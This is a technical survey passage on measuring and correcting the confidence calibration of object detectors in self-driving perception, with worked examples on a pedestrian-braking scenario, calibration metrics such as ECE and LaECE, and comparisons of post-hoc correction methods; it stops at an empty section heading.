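# Calibrating and Verifying Object Classifiers in Safety-Critical Perception

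## From camera image to classified object

A self-driving vehicle's cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) deliver raw data many times a second. Software turns this data into a list of surrounding objects, such as a parked van on the right, an oncoming car and a pedestrian at the kerb. Another program, the planner, uses this list to compute how to steer and brake. The object classifier is the part of the perception software that assigns a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" to something in the sensor data. It is nearly always a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to labelled examples. Most classifiers are part of an object detector, a network that locates objects with boxes and classifies them. Perception software for trains and aircraft has the same task, but classifies signals and runways instead of pedestrians.

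It is hard to show that such a classifier deserves trust, and Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain why in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers can specify everything a component should do and then test it against that specification. But nobody can write down complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers supply example images instead, so an assessor has no complete specification to check the network against. The assessor can at least insist on a clear operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. The domain matters because an error rate measured on dry roads at noon is weak evidence about a domain that includes fog.

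In an example used again in later calculations, a car travels at 50 km/h toward a pedestrian on the road. The pedestrian is visible from 60 m, and the car's camera takes 10 images a second. The detector has to find the pedestrian in those images early and consistently enough for the car to brake in time.

### One image through the detector

For each image, the detector returns a set of detections. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines a detection as a box (position, width and height), a class from a fixed list, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

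The network's early layers, called the backbone, compute features, typically by sliding small filters over the image to produce a coarser grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers that represent edges and textures in the patch of image beneath it, and in deeper layers, shapes that resemble a leg or a wheel.

Detectors differ in how they derive candidate boxes from this grid. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, places template boxes called anchors over every cell, typically nine per cell (three sizes in each of three shapes). For each anchor, it estimates whether an object of any kind is present and how far to shift and stretch the template to fit it. The second stage classifies the most promising boxes. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The original version divided the image into 7 × 7 cells, and each cell predicted two boxes but only one set of class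 probabilities, so the network could not separate several small objects in the same cell. Later versions produce far more candidates. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a version with 8,400 per image.

Each candidate has class scores, whose components depend on the detector's design. The original YOLO computes the final score by multiplying the probability of the class given that an object is present, the probability that an object is present, and the expected overlap between the predicted and true boxes. A middling score can therefore come from a tight box around a possible pedestrian or a loose box around a definite one.

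Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the candidate with the highest score, deleting every other candidate whose overlap with it exceeds a limit, and repeating this with the rest. If two people walk close together, the box around the one behind may overlap the other so much that NMS deletes it as a duplicate. According to *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026), fixed limits of this kind often remove valid detections or let false ones through. Some networks don't need NMS. DETR, a transformer-based detector, is trained to produce one box per object, and so is the default branch of YOLO26, which returns at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues keep YOLO26's dense branch, which uses NMS, as an option because it is usually slightly more accurate.

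Many weak detections survive even then, so the engineer must choose a score threshold below which the system discards them. The usual benchmark figure, mean average precision, summarises performance over a range of thresholds, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that a deployed system needs a single one, such as 0.5. YOLO26 reaches a mean average precision between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, depending on the size of the network. These figures do not measure how many pedestrians a car would miss at a threshold of 0.5.

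Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses real objects. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, using road images and an older YOLO detector. They set a threshold on clear daytime images to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering it enough to get back to 20% at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. False alarms appear in the object list, where later checks may catch them, but a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving.

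### From detections to braking

A basic detector processes each image separately, so a tracker has to link its detections over time. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure. For each object it is already following, the tracker predicts where the box should appear in the new image. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates motion from noisy measurements, and assumes that the object keeps its speed. It then compares the predicted boxes with the new detections, picks the pairing that fits best overall, and corrects each matched track. The tracker starts a tentative track for any confident detection left unmatched, and keeps unmatched tracks for a limited number of images in case the object is only briefly hidden.

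The waiting times in this procedure matter for safety. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track only after five matches and at least half a second, and drops a confirmed track after more than half a second without a match. The wait for confirmation screens out phantoms that last for an image or two, but it also delays the report of real objects. In the pedestrian example, the tracker would report the pedestrian to the planner no sooner than half a second after the first detection.

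The planner works in metres rather than pixels. It uses each object's position on the road, size, speed and class, which the perception software derives from camera geometry or from lidar and radar. Short gaps in an object's track can seriously disrupt planning. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway drives in which the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the object list. When the gap exceeded 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the returning vehicle as a new one and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The results would differ with another controller, but any system that waits to confirm a new object can lose time in this way.

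### Counting and sorting the errors

To count errors, an assessor needs images in which people have marked the true boxes, and a rule for matching detections to them. The most common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of a predicted box A and a true box B divided by the area the two cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. A detection is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. A detection that matches nothing is a false positive, and so is a second box on an object that already has a better one. A real object without a matching detection is a false negative, or miss. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the miss rate is FN / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the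 detector misses. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are correct.

The IoU limit turns a gradual difference in overlap into a pass or a fail. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives the height of a pedestrian 22 m away as about 190 pixels for the camera behind Cityscapes, a public set of street images. That scales to roughly 70 pixels at 60 m. Suppose the true box is 70 pixels high and 30 wide, and the predicted box has the right size but sits 7 pixels too far to the left. The IoU is 23/37, or 0.62, and the detection counts as correct. If the box is 11 pixels too far to the left, the IoU falls to 19/41, or 0.46, and the assessor records two errors, a false positive and a miss, although the car has nearly the same information as before. Other tests use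 different matching rules. The driving dataset nuScenes, for instance, matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, with a limit such as 2 m. Error rates from two tests are comparable only if both use the same matching rule.

For the object list that reaches the planner, Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors by what is wrong:

- Classification: the list has the pedestrian as a cyclist.
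- State: the position, size or speed is off, for example when a road user appears slower than it is.
- Existence: a real object is absent from the list, or the list contains one that is not there.

These kinds of error do not match the three counts one-to-one. If the detector draws a perfect box around a pedestrian but labels the pedestrian a cyclist, it adds both a false positive for cyclists and a miss for pedestrians. Testing the classifier on single images would also not reveal some faults. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes late perception, for instance from an overloaded processor, and blind regions that the sensors fail to observe.

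How much an error matters depends on where it happens. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated phantom objects by how much a car would slow down for them and missed objects by how hard it would have to brake. On two driving datasets, 65 to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, but it suggests that a simple error count mixes a few dangerous errors with many harmless ones. Feifel and colleagues criticize a common pedestrian benchmark on similar grounds, because its selection rules can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. They separately evaluate clearly visible pedestrians within 22 m, the distance they calculate a car needs for emergency braking from 30 km/h on a road with poor grip.

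### Why a score need not be a probability

Most people would take a score of 0.94 to mean that the object is a pedestrian with 94% probability. The arithmetic behind the score does not support that reading. The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number for each class, a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into scores p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but the formula guarantees nothing else. With logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background, the pedestrian score is 0.94. Doubling all three logits raises it to 0.997 without changing the ranking of the classes. Neither score need reflect how often such detections are correct. Many detectors use the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which scores each class separately, but its scores need not reflect accuracy either. Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence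 Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that the softmax output has the form of a probability distribution but need not be the true one, and that networks are often overconfident.

Training explains part of this. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, compares the scores with a label that gives the true class 1 and every other class 0. The penalty keeps shrinking as the score for the true class approaches 1, so a network can keep reducing it by enlarging its logits long after it classifies the training images correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this among the sources of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work in which some classifiers were overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data, so the explanation many researchers add, that large networks memorise their training data, cannot account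 for every case. In a detector, post-processing also changes calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that the object scores of Faster R-CNN were too low before post-processing and too high after it.

### What an assessor may want to establish

Someone who has to approve the car in the example could ask for evidence that its confidence scores are accurate. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* that if the scores are accurate, 90 of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration methods compare the scores with how often detections are correct on labelled data, and adjust the scores where the two differ.

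The assessor may also want to know that the classification stays the same under specified changes to the image, so that a pedestrian is not classified as a signpost when the image is slightly darker. Formal verification addresses this with a mathematical proof that covers every altered image in a specified set.

A third claim is that errors are rare enough in use. Conformal prediction and statistical verification address this claim by using samples to set or estimate limits on the system's error rate.

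Establishing one claim does not establish the others. Accurate scores do not account for missed objects, because an object that the detector never reported has no score. A proof that the classifier's answer is stable can hold even when the answer is wrong. A detector with a low average miss rate can still miss the same pedestrian in image after image while the car covers the 60 m.

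## Measuring whether a detector's confidence scores are accurate

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

This condition covers only the class with the highest score, while a stricter one covers the probability of every class. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde et al., 2024) gives the example of a detector that returns 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for e-scooter rider. For a car using this detector to prepare for both possibilities, both probabilities have to be accurate.

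In a detector, "correct" also depends on the box. Küppers and colleagues, whose 2020 paper introduced the measure most researchers still use, count every true positive as correct. Calibration then means that the score equals the precision. Their full definition requires this for every class, box position and box size, not just on average:

P(correct | score = p, class, box) = p

Instead of a fixed IoU limit, *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) lets correctness be any number between 0 and 1 that rises with the overlap. If correctness is the IoU itself, detections with a score of 0.8 should have an average IoU of 0.8 with the real objects. The right choice depends on what the car does with the score. A fixed limit suits a function that only has to know whether someone is on the road, but steering around that person also requires a box that fits them closely.

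### Four measures and a worked example

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins by score. If bin m holds nₘ predictions with average score conf(m), and a share acc(m) of them is correct, then:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Detection ECE (D-ECE) uses precision instead of accuracy:

D-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |prec(m) − conf(m)|

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, object that two detectors can have the same precision although one draws much tighter boxes. Their localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) multiplies the precision in each bin by the average IoU of the correct detections there. They compute it for each class and then average over the classes:

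LaECE (one class) = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |prec(m) × IoU(m) − conf(m)|

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each score pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a pedestrian detector returns 1,000 detections on a set of labelled images, and they fall into three bins:

| Detections | Mean score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Contribution to the error |
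|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 528 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.0420 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 175 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.062 (strictly a D-ECE, since the table uses precision), so the scores differ from the observed precision by about six percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.75 lie below it, so the detector is overconfident at those scores, and the point for 0.55 lies above it, so the detector is underconfident there. The points don't show how many detections are in each bin, so a useful diagram also has bars for the counts. Huseljic and colleagues compared two detectors whose curves would be misleading without those counts. Faster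 R-CNN's curve looked closer to the diagonal than DETR's, but Faster R-CNN had the larger error because more of its detections had middling scores.

The counts also determine how reliable each point is. With 600 detections, a precision of 0.88 has a 95% margin of about ±0.03, so the overconfidence is very unlikely to be chance. With 150 detections, the margin around 0.60 is about ±0.08, and the detector may not be underconfident at all. Both margins assume independent detections. The car in the braking example takes about 40 images of the same pedestrian, which are not independent and give much less information than images of 40 different people.

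The other measures give different figures for the same detections. If the correct boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, the LaECE is 0.206, because it compares the scores with each bin's precision multiplied by that IoU, which gives 0.70, 0.56 and 0.48. If every detection has exactly the mean score of its bin, the Brier score is 0.156. Replacing the scores with the observed precisions would lower it only to 0.152. The remaining 0.152 arises because the bins contain both correct and incorrect detections, so a Brier score on its own does not measure calibration.

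### Missed pedestrians

Suppose the same images contain another 207 pedestrians for whom the detector returned nothing. It has found 793 of 1,000, so its recall is 79.3%. The ECE is still 0.062, and the other measures also stay the same, because they all use only the detections.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call this local calibration because it concerns only what the detector returns. For global calibration, they treat a missed object as a detection with a score of 0 that should have been 1. Their quadratic score adds up the squared differences without dividing by the number of detections, so each miss adds 1. In the example, including the misses raises the quadratic score from 156 to 363.

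The measures were tested on YOLOv5 detectors by adding noise and blur to the images in five steps. The measures that count misses worsened at every step, and on one dataset they nearly doubled. D-ECE rose slightly at first and then fell, so the detector seemed to improve as the images became harder to recognise. However, the measures that count misses combine misleading confidence scores and missed objects into one number, so an assessor learns more from seeing D-ECE and the miss rate side by side.

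### The number of bins, and doing without them

With a single bin, the example has a mean score of 0.84 and a precision of 0.793. The ECE is then 0.047 instead of 0.062, because the underconfident detections partly cancel the overconfident ones. Very narrow bins can make the ECE too high, because each bin holds few detections. Four detections can only have a precision of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so if their score is 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 even when 0.9 is the correct probability. Popordanoska and colleagues follow earlier papers in using 20 bins for D-ECE and 25 for LaECE. These numbers are conventions, and ECEs are hard to compare unless the number of bins is reported with each.

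Density-based estimators replace the bins with a weighted average. For each detection v with score sᵥ, the estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues averages the correctness z of all the other detections, with weights k that shrink as the scores move apart:

CE = (1 / n) · Σᵥ | Σᵤ k(sᵥ, sᵤ) · zᵤ / Σᵤ k(sᵥ, sᵤ) − sᵥ |, where u runs over all detections except v

The estimate weights detections by how close their scores are, so for a detection with a score of 0.90, another with 0.89 counts heavily and one with 0.60 hardly at all. A tiny change in score can no longer shift the result by moving a detection into another bin. The estimate also approaches the true calibration error as the data grows, which a fixed set of bins does not guarantee. Because it changes smoothly with the scores, engineers can include it in the training objective. When Popordanoska and colleagues trained a finished RetinaNet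 detector this way for three more passes over the data, its calibration error on COCO fell from 21.9% to 9.7%, while its average precision fell from 30.8 to 30.1.

The gain is smaller for an assessor. On artificial data with a known calibration error, the density-based estimator and D-ECE performed about equally well, and both came close to the true value with a few thousand detections. Someone also has to choose the width of the density-based estimator's weighting function, although the data can guide the choice. The estimator's computation grows with the square of the number of detections, and it still leaves out missed objects.

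### What counts as correct

The IoU limit can change which detector looks better calibrated. Popordanoska and colleagues measured calibration error for the same scores at two limits on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. At a limit of 0.5, the error was 8.0% for RetinaNet and 15.8% for FCOS, another one-stage detector. At 0.75, it was 17.9% for RetinaNet and 15.6% for FCOS. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 17.0% to 28.8%.

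A fixed IoU limit is also stricter for small objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) calculates that after a shift of two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically, a box of 32 × 96 pixels has an IoU of 0.87, but one of 4 × 12 pixels has an IoU of 0.30 and counts as wrong. People are that small in the paper's images, which come from infrared cameras on drones. The paper compares IoU with a measure that depends on the shift in pixels but not on box size. This measure accepted 83.8% of detections that had an IoU below 0.5 and no other real object nearby to match. Pedestrians look larger in road-camera images, but the box around the distant pedestrian in the braking example would also count as wrong after a shift of 11 pixels. Some apparent overconfidence at long range may therefore come from a strict matching rule.

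The labels can also be wrong, but *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) points out that standard evaluation treats them as certain. If the annotators overlooked 12 pedestrians that the detector found with scores near 0.95, the true precision in that bin is 540 out of 600, or 0.90 instead of 0.88, which removes more than a quarter of the measured gap.

### Which detections enter the calculation

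Adding 1,000 wrong detections with a score of 0 to the example would halve the ECE to 0.031. These detections are perfectly calibrated, since none of them is correct, but useless to the car. Oksuz and colleagues ran this experiment on COCO, where an image contains 7.3 objects on average. Benchmark software usually keeps up to 100 detections per image, and the ATSS detector returned an average of 86.4. When they filled the remaining places with one-pixel dummy boxes, LaECE fell and average precision did not change. They recommend keeping only detections above a score threshold. The thresholds with the lowest overall detection error, about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, left around six detections per image.

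Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found a related difficulty in DETR and its successors. These networks return hundreds of predictions per image. They learn to give one prediction per object a calibrated score and the others scores close to zero, even when the boxes of those other predictions are accurate. Engineers using the detector can't tell for certain which prediction is calibrated, so the calibration of the output depends on how they filter it. Many studies keep predictions that score above 0.3, which works for some DETR variants but may not work for others. They propose an error measure that groups predictions by real object and increases with both missed objects and leftover duplicates.

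They also found that average precision is highest when the evaluation keeps every prediction, while ECE can become very low when the evaluation discards nearly all of them. A developer could therefore report that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.05 and has an ECE of 0.062 at a threshold of 0.5. Both figures could be true, but no car would achieve both at once, because at 0.5 this detector finds only 79.3% of pedestrians. Accuracy and calibration must be measured on the same detections, those that remain at the threshold the car will use. According to work by Kuzucu and colleagues, summarised in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, common test protocols do not ensure this.

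### Classes and the background

A street dataset has far more cars than cyclists, so an average over all detections mostly reflects calibration on cars. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures D-ECE and LaECE for 3D detection on the driving dataset nuScenes. It computes each measure per class and then averages across classes, so that rare classes count equally. However, a class with few detections adds a lot of noise to the result.

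Averaging the reliability curves of different classes can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one class can cancel underconfidence in another. Averaging the classes' calibration errors avoids this. Huseljic and colleagues show the problem with DETR and Faster R-CNN. They took detectors trained on COCO and adjusted the last layers for a small task with only giraffes and elephants. The detectors were overconfident about both animals and underconfident about the background, the extra class for "no object here", yet the averaged curve ran close to the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration.

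On this task, DETR's error was 0.019 for the highest-scoring class and 0.053 over all classes. Faster R-CNN's was 0.061 and 0.140. Checking only the highest-scoring class can therefore miss poor probabilities for the other classes. With all 80 COCO classes, however, DETR's error was lower over all classes (0.030) than for the highest-scoring class (0.046), probably because most of the 80 probabilities for any box are close to zero and add almost no error. Including the background also affects the result. On a task with ten classes of road users and street objects, Faster R-CNN's error over all classes was 0.085 with the background and 0.061 in a precision-based variant that ignores background predictions.

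Removing the post-processing lowered Faster R-CNN's error over all classes from 0.085 to 0.030 on the street task. The dummy-box effect may again explain part of this drop, since the unfiltered output contains many boxes that are easy to recognise as background. An assessor should still judge the filtered output, because that is what the car receives.

Huseljic and colleagues repeated the street task with images from another collection. DETR's error for the highest-scoring class rose from 0.036 to 0.067, but the overall distribution of its uncertainty barely changed, so the scores did not reflect the rise in error. On the animal task the error did not rise, probably because the animals in the new images were larger and easier to detect. When the images showed only unknown kinds of objects, both detectors assigned a high probability to background, so a car using either detector could not distinguish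 unknown objects, such as a flock of sheep, from an empty road.

### Box size and image position

An average can also hide poor calibration in a group within a single class. Suppose that of the 600 detections with a mean score of 0.95, 500 have large boxes and 465 of these are correct, while 100 have small boxes and 63 are correct. The total is still 528 and the ECE is still 0.062. But detections scored 0.95 are correct 93% of the time for near pedestrians, whose boxes are large, and 63% of the time for distant ones, whose boxes are small.

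Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, found this kind of difference in real detectors. For people in COCO images, detections with the same score had different precision depending on the size of the box. They also proved that such a bias lowers the expected average precision. Average precision depends on how the scores rank the detections, and its expected value is highest when that ranking matches their probabilities of being correct. For example, if there are two real objects and two independent detections with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 of being correct, the expected average precision is 0.69 when the better detection ranks first and 0.59 when it ranks second. If small boxes get the same scores as large ones but are less often correct, some detections are bound to be ranked in the wrong order.

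To test the proof, Gilg and colleagues split the detections of each class into three size groups and replaced each score with the precision of the detections in its confidence bin. For the CenterNet detector, mean average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7. The bins erased the small score differences that rank detections within a group, and some bins contained no detections. After they interpolated between bins and gave each bin the same number of detections, mean average precision rose to 40.4. Across nine detectors, the change on the COCO benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.6. Two-stage detectors gained nothing, and larger networks generally gained less than smaller ones.

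These detectors are now outdated, so the size of the effect has to be measured again in current networks. The gains are also a poor guide to safety because they measure how much the ranking improved, not how wrong the scores of small boxes were. Gilg and colleagues plot curves for each size group but don't report the calibration error for each group.

Popordanoska and colleagues report calibration error separately for small and large objects, averaged over ten IoU thresholds. Faster R-CNN's error on Pascal VOC was 47.7% for small objects and 30.8% for large ones. On COCO it was 35.7% for small objects and 40.8% for large ones, so an assessor cannot assume that confidence scores are always less accurate for small objects. A detector can also have similar calibration errors for both sizes but detect large objects much better. On Cityscapes, FCOS had errors of 28.4% for small objects and 28.1%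 for large ones, but its average precision was 10.7 for small objects and 56.9 for large ones.

Calibration error can also vary with position in the image. Küppers and colleagues found in 2020 that the R-FCN detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of COCO images, where, they note, a pedestrian stepping onto the road from the side first appears. To measure this, they sort detections into bins by position and box size as well as by score. Ten bins for the score and five each for horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 6,250 bins, so 1,000 detections would leave most of them empty. A few groups chosen for their importance to braking are more practical.

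### A test that combines calibration with the other demands

Oksuz and colleagues designed a test in 2023 that asks more of a detector than calibrated scores. It also has to recognise images on which it should not be trusted, and reject them. For the driving version, they trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, on nuImages, a set of street images, and tested them on three kinds of images:

- 45,000 street images from a different dataset, which the detector had to accept.
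- Three altered copies of each of these, with one of 15 disturbances such as noise, blur or fog at low, medium or high strength. The detector was free to reject the strongest.
- 110,000 images without any of the objects it was trained to find, which it had to reject.

They rejected an image if the average score of its three most confident detections was too low. They had no unfamiliar images for setting this limit, so they used ordinary validation images with the objects blacked out. They also set a score threshold for each class and corrected the scores with a linear fit.

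The correction reduced ATSS's LaECE on the unaltered street images from 16.8% to 9.0%. The detection error, which combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, stayed at 70.6% because changing the scores doesn't find missed objects or improve boxes. In the complete test, where the detector could also reject images, ATSS had a LaECE of 8.8% and a detection error of 71.5% on the unaltered images. On the altered images, its LaECE was lower, at 6.8%, but its detection error was higher, at 81.5%, so the detector would seem to cope better with altered images if judged only by calibration.

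The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. It combines the quality of the accept-or-reject decisions with detection and calibration on the unaltered and altered images. On the driving images, ATSS scored 44.7% and Faster R-CNN 43.0%. In a second version with everyday photographs, the best of four detectors scored 43.5%. The accept-or-reject decisions were the strongest part, at 85.8% for ATSS on the driving images, while missed and badly located objects lowered the overall scores. Newer detectors would probably score higher, but the design still works as a template because all its figures come from detectors set up as they would be in use.

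### What an assessor should ask to see

In the braking example, the assessor should ask for results from the exact version of the detector that will be in the car, with its final post-processing and score threshold. The report on those results should give the IoU limit, the number of bins and the number of detections in each bin. For each class that affects braking, it should show a reliability diagram next to the miss rate for the same images.

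The assessor should also ask for separate figures for pedestrians between about 70 and 190 pixels high, the range that matters in the braking example, and for those near the left and right edges of the image. Each group needs enough different people, and the report should count people as well as images. Margins of error should be calculated by resampling whole drives, because the detections within one drive are not independent. Finally, someone should check by hand a sample of the confident detections that the labels mark as wrong, to find out how many are real pedestrians the annotators missed.

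## Correcting the scores and checking them in new conditions

When measurements show that a detector's scores are inaccurate, engineers can often correct them without changing the network, a method called post-hoc calibration. They run the trained detector on labelled images not used in its training, compare the scores with how often the detections are right, and fit a function that turns each raw score into a more accurate one. The car's software then applies this function to the score of every detection. Alternatively, engineers can change the training so that the network itself produces more accurate scores.

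### Four ways to rescale a score

Histogram binning replaces each detection's score with the observed precision of its bin. For the 1,000 pedestrian detections in the earlier example, the mean scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 become 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60. The ECE on those images falls to zero, but only because the new scores were calculated from the same images, so the method needs a test on other images. In such a test on COCO in 2020, Küppers and colleagues used 15 bins and reduced the D-ECE of Faster R-CNN from 19.2% to 0.9%. However, the 600 detections in the top bin now share one score and can no longer be ranked against each other, a drawback that Gilg and colleagues also found.

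Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax or sigmoid function. If the logits of two classes differ by 2, the score of the higher class is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1 and the score to 0.73, but the order of the classes stays the same. Engineers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out images.

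A temperature above 1 pulls every two-class score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes every score away from it. The example detector scores too high at 0.95 and too low at 0.55, so no single temperature can fix both. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, adds a shift. It converts the raw score p into a logit z = ln(p / (1 − p)) and then computes:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

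Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. The table applies both methods to the example, with values chosen to match the top bin:

| Raw score | Observed precision | Temperature scaling (T = 1.48) | Platt scaling (a = 0.58, b = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The ECE falls from 0.062 to 0.016 with the temperature and to less than 0.005 with Platt scaling.

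Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It sorts the detections by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has lower precision. If 70 of 100 detections near 0.75 are correct but only 68 of 100 near 0.80, it merges them and gives all 200 a score of 0.69. The corrected score is a step function fitted to the data, so with few detections the steps also reflect chance. If the 20 most confident detections all happen to be correct, they get a score of 1. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, warn that both histogram binning and isotonic regression can be unstable for this reason and may transfer poorly to scores that were rare in the fitting data.

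### Corrections that use box size and position

The top bin of the example mixes 500 large boxes, of which 93% are correct, with 100 small ones, of which 63% are correct. A correction that uses only the score gives them all 0.88, which is 5 points too low for near pedestrians and 25 points too high for distant ones.

Küppers and colleagues therefore included the box's position and size in the correction. Their extended logistic scaling multiplies the logit and the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height by one weight each and adds a constant, so it has six parameters. A version that also models how these quantities vary together has 61. They fitted both on 70% of the COCO images, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

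The benefit depended on the detector. For the one-stage detector SSD, the calibration error across scores and box sizes was 11.4%. Logistic scaling of the score alone reduced it only to 10.7%. Including width and height reduced it to 5.6%, or to 4.7% with beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling that can bend the curve differently near 0 and near 1. For Faster R-CNN, most of the gain came from the score alone. Its error across score, position and size fell from 15.3% to 5.8% with ordinary logistic scaling and to 4.9% with the 61-parameter version. Histogram binning did less well with all five quantities because even three bins for each make 243 bins to fill.

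Ordinary ECE can be lower for the worse correction here. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* with artificial data in which the scores are accurate in the middle of the image and too high near the edges. A correction based on the score alone lowers all scores until the average is right, which makes the scores in the middle too low. In the 2020 version of this example, it still had a lower ordinary ECE (1.1%) than the position-dependent correction (2.2%). To find out whether a box-dependent correction helps, an assessor has to measure the error separately by size or position.

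### Training for calibration, and a fairer comparison

Training methods add a penalty for miscalibration or overconfidence to the objective. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, some penalise very confident outputs directly, and others discourage large differences between logits. Label smoothing and focal loss, which many engineers use for other reasons, also tend to lower confidence. All these methods require retraining, so they don't help someone who has bought a finished detector.

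Papers that proposed such methods for detectors usually found them better than post-hoc correction. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, traced this result to several faults in the comparisons.

The papers compared against only temperature scaling, which they fitted on images from another collection, using Objects365 for detectors trained on COCO and the driving dataset BDD100K for those trained on Cityscapes. The choice of fitting images alone could make a correction increase the error. Deformable DETR, a faster-training successor of DETR, had a D-ECE of 12.8% on COCO without any correction. Isotonic regression raised it to 14.2% when fitted on Objects365, but lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on COCO images. Cal-DETR, the best of the training methods, reached 8.7%.

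The baseline network was also badly trained on Cityscapes. The papers had copied the training schedule for COCO, but Cityscapes has about 40 times fewer images, so the network was trained for far fewer steps. Kuzucu and colleagues trained four times longer on larger images, which lowered plain Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 13.8% to 2.9% and raised its average precision from 26.8 to 36.1. Cal-DETR, trained the same way, reached a D-ECE of 4.0% and an average precision of 34.9, so it no longer outperformed the baseline.

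The score threshold also mattered. The papers calculated D-ECE on detections scoring above 0.3 but average precision on the top 100 detections per image. Temperature scaling fitted on the wrong images still beat Cal-DETR at every threshold Kuzucu and colleagues plotted except 0.3.

They also object to averaging D-ECE over several IoU limits. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.6 with a real pedestrian. At a limit of 0.5 the box is correct and its score p should be 1, while at 0.75 it is wrong and p should be 0. The average of the two errors is ((1 − p) + p) / 2, which is 0.5 for any p. This weakens the comparison of small and large objects that Popordanoska and colleagues made, described earlier, because it averages D-ECE over ten limits.

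### The new protocol and its results

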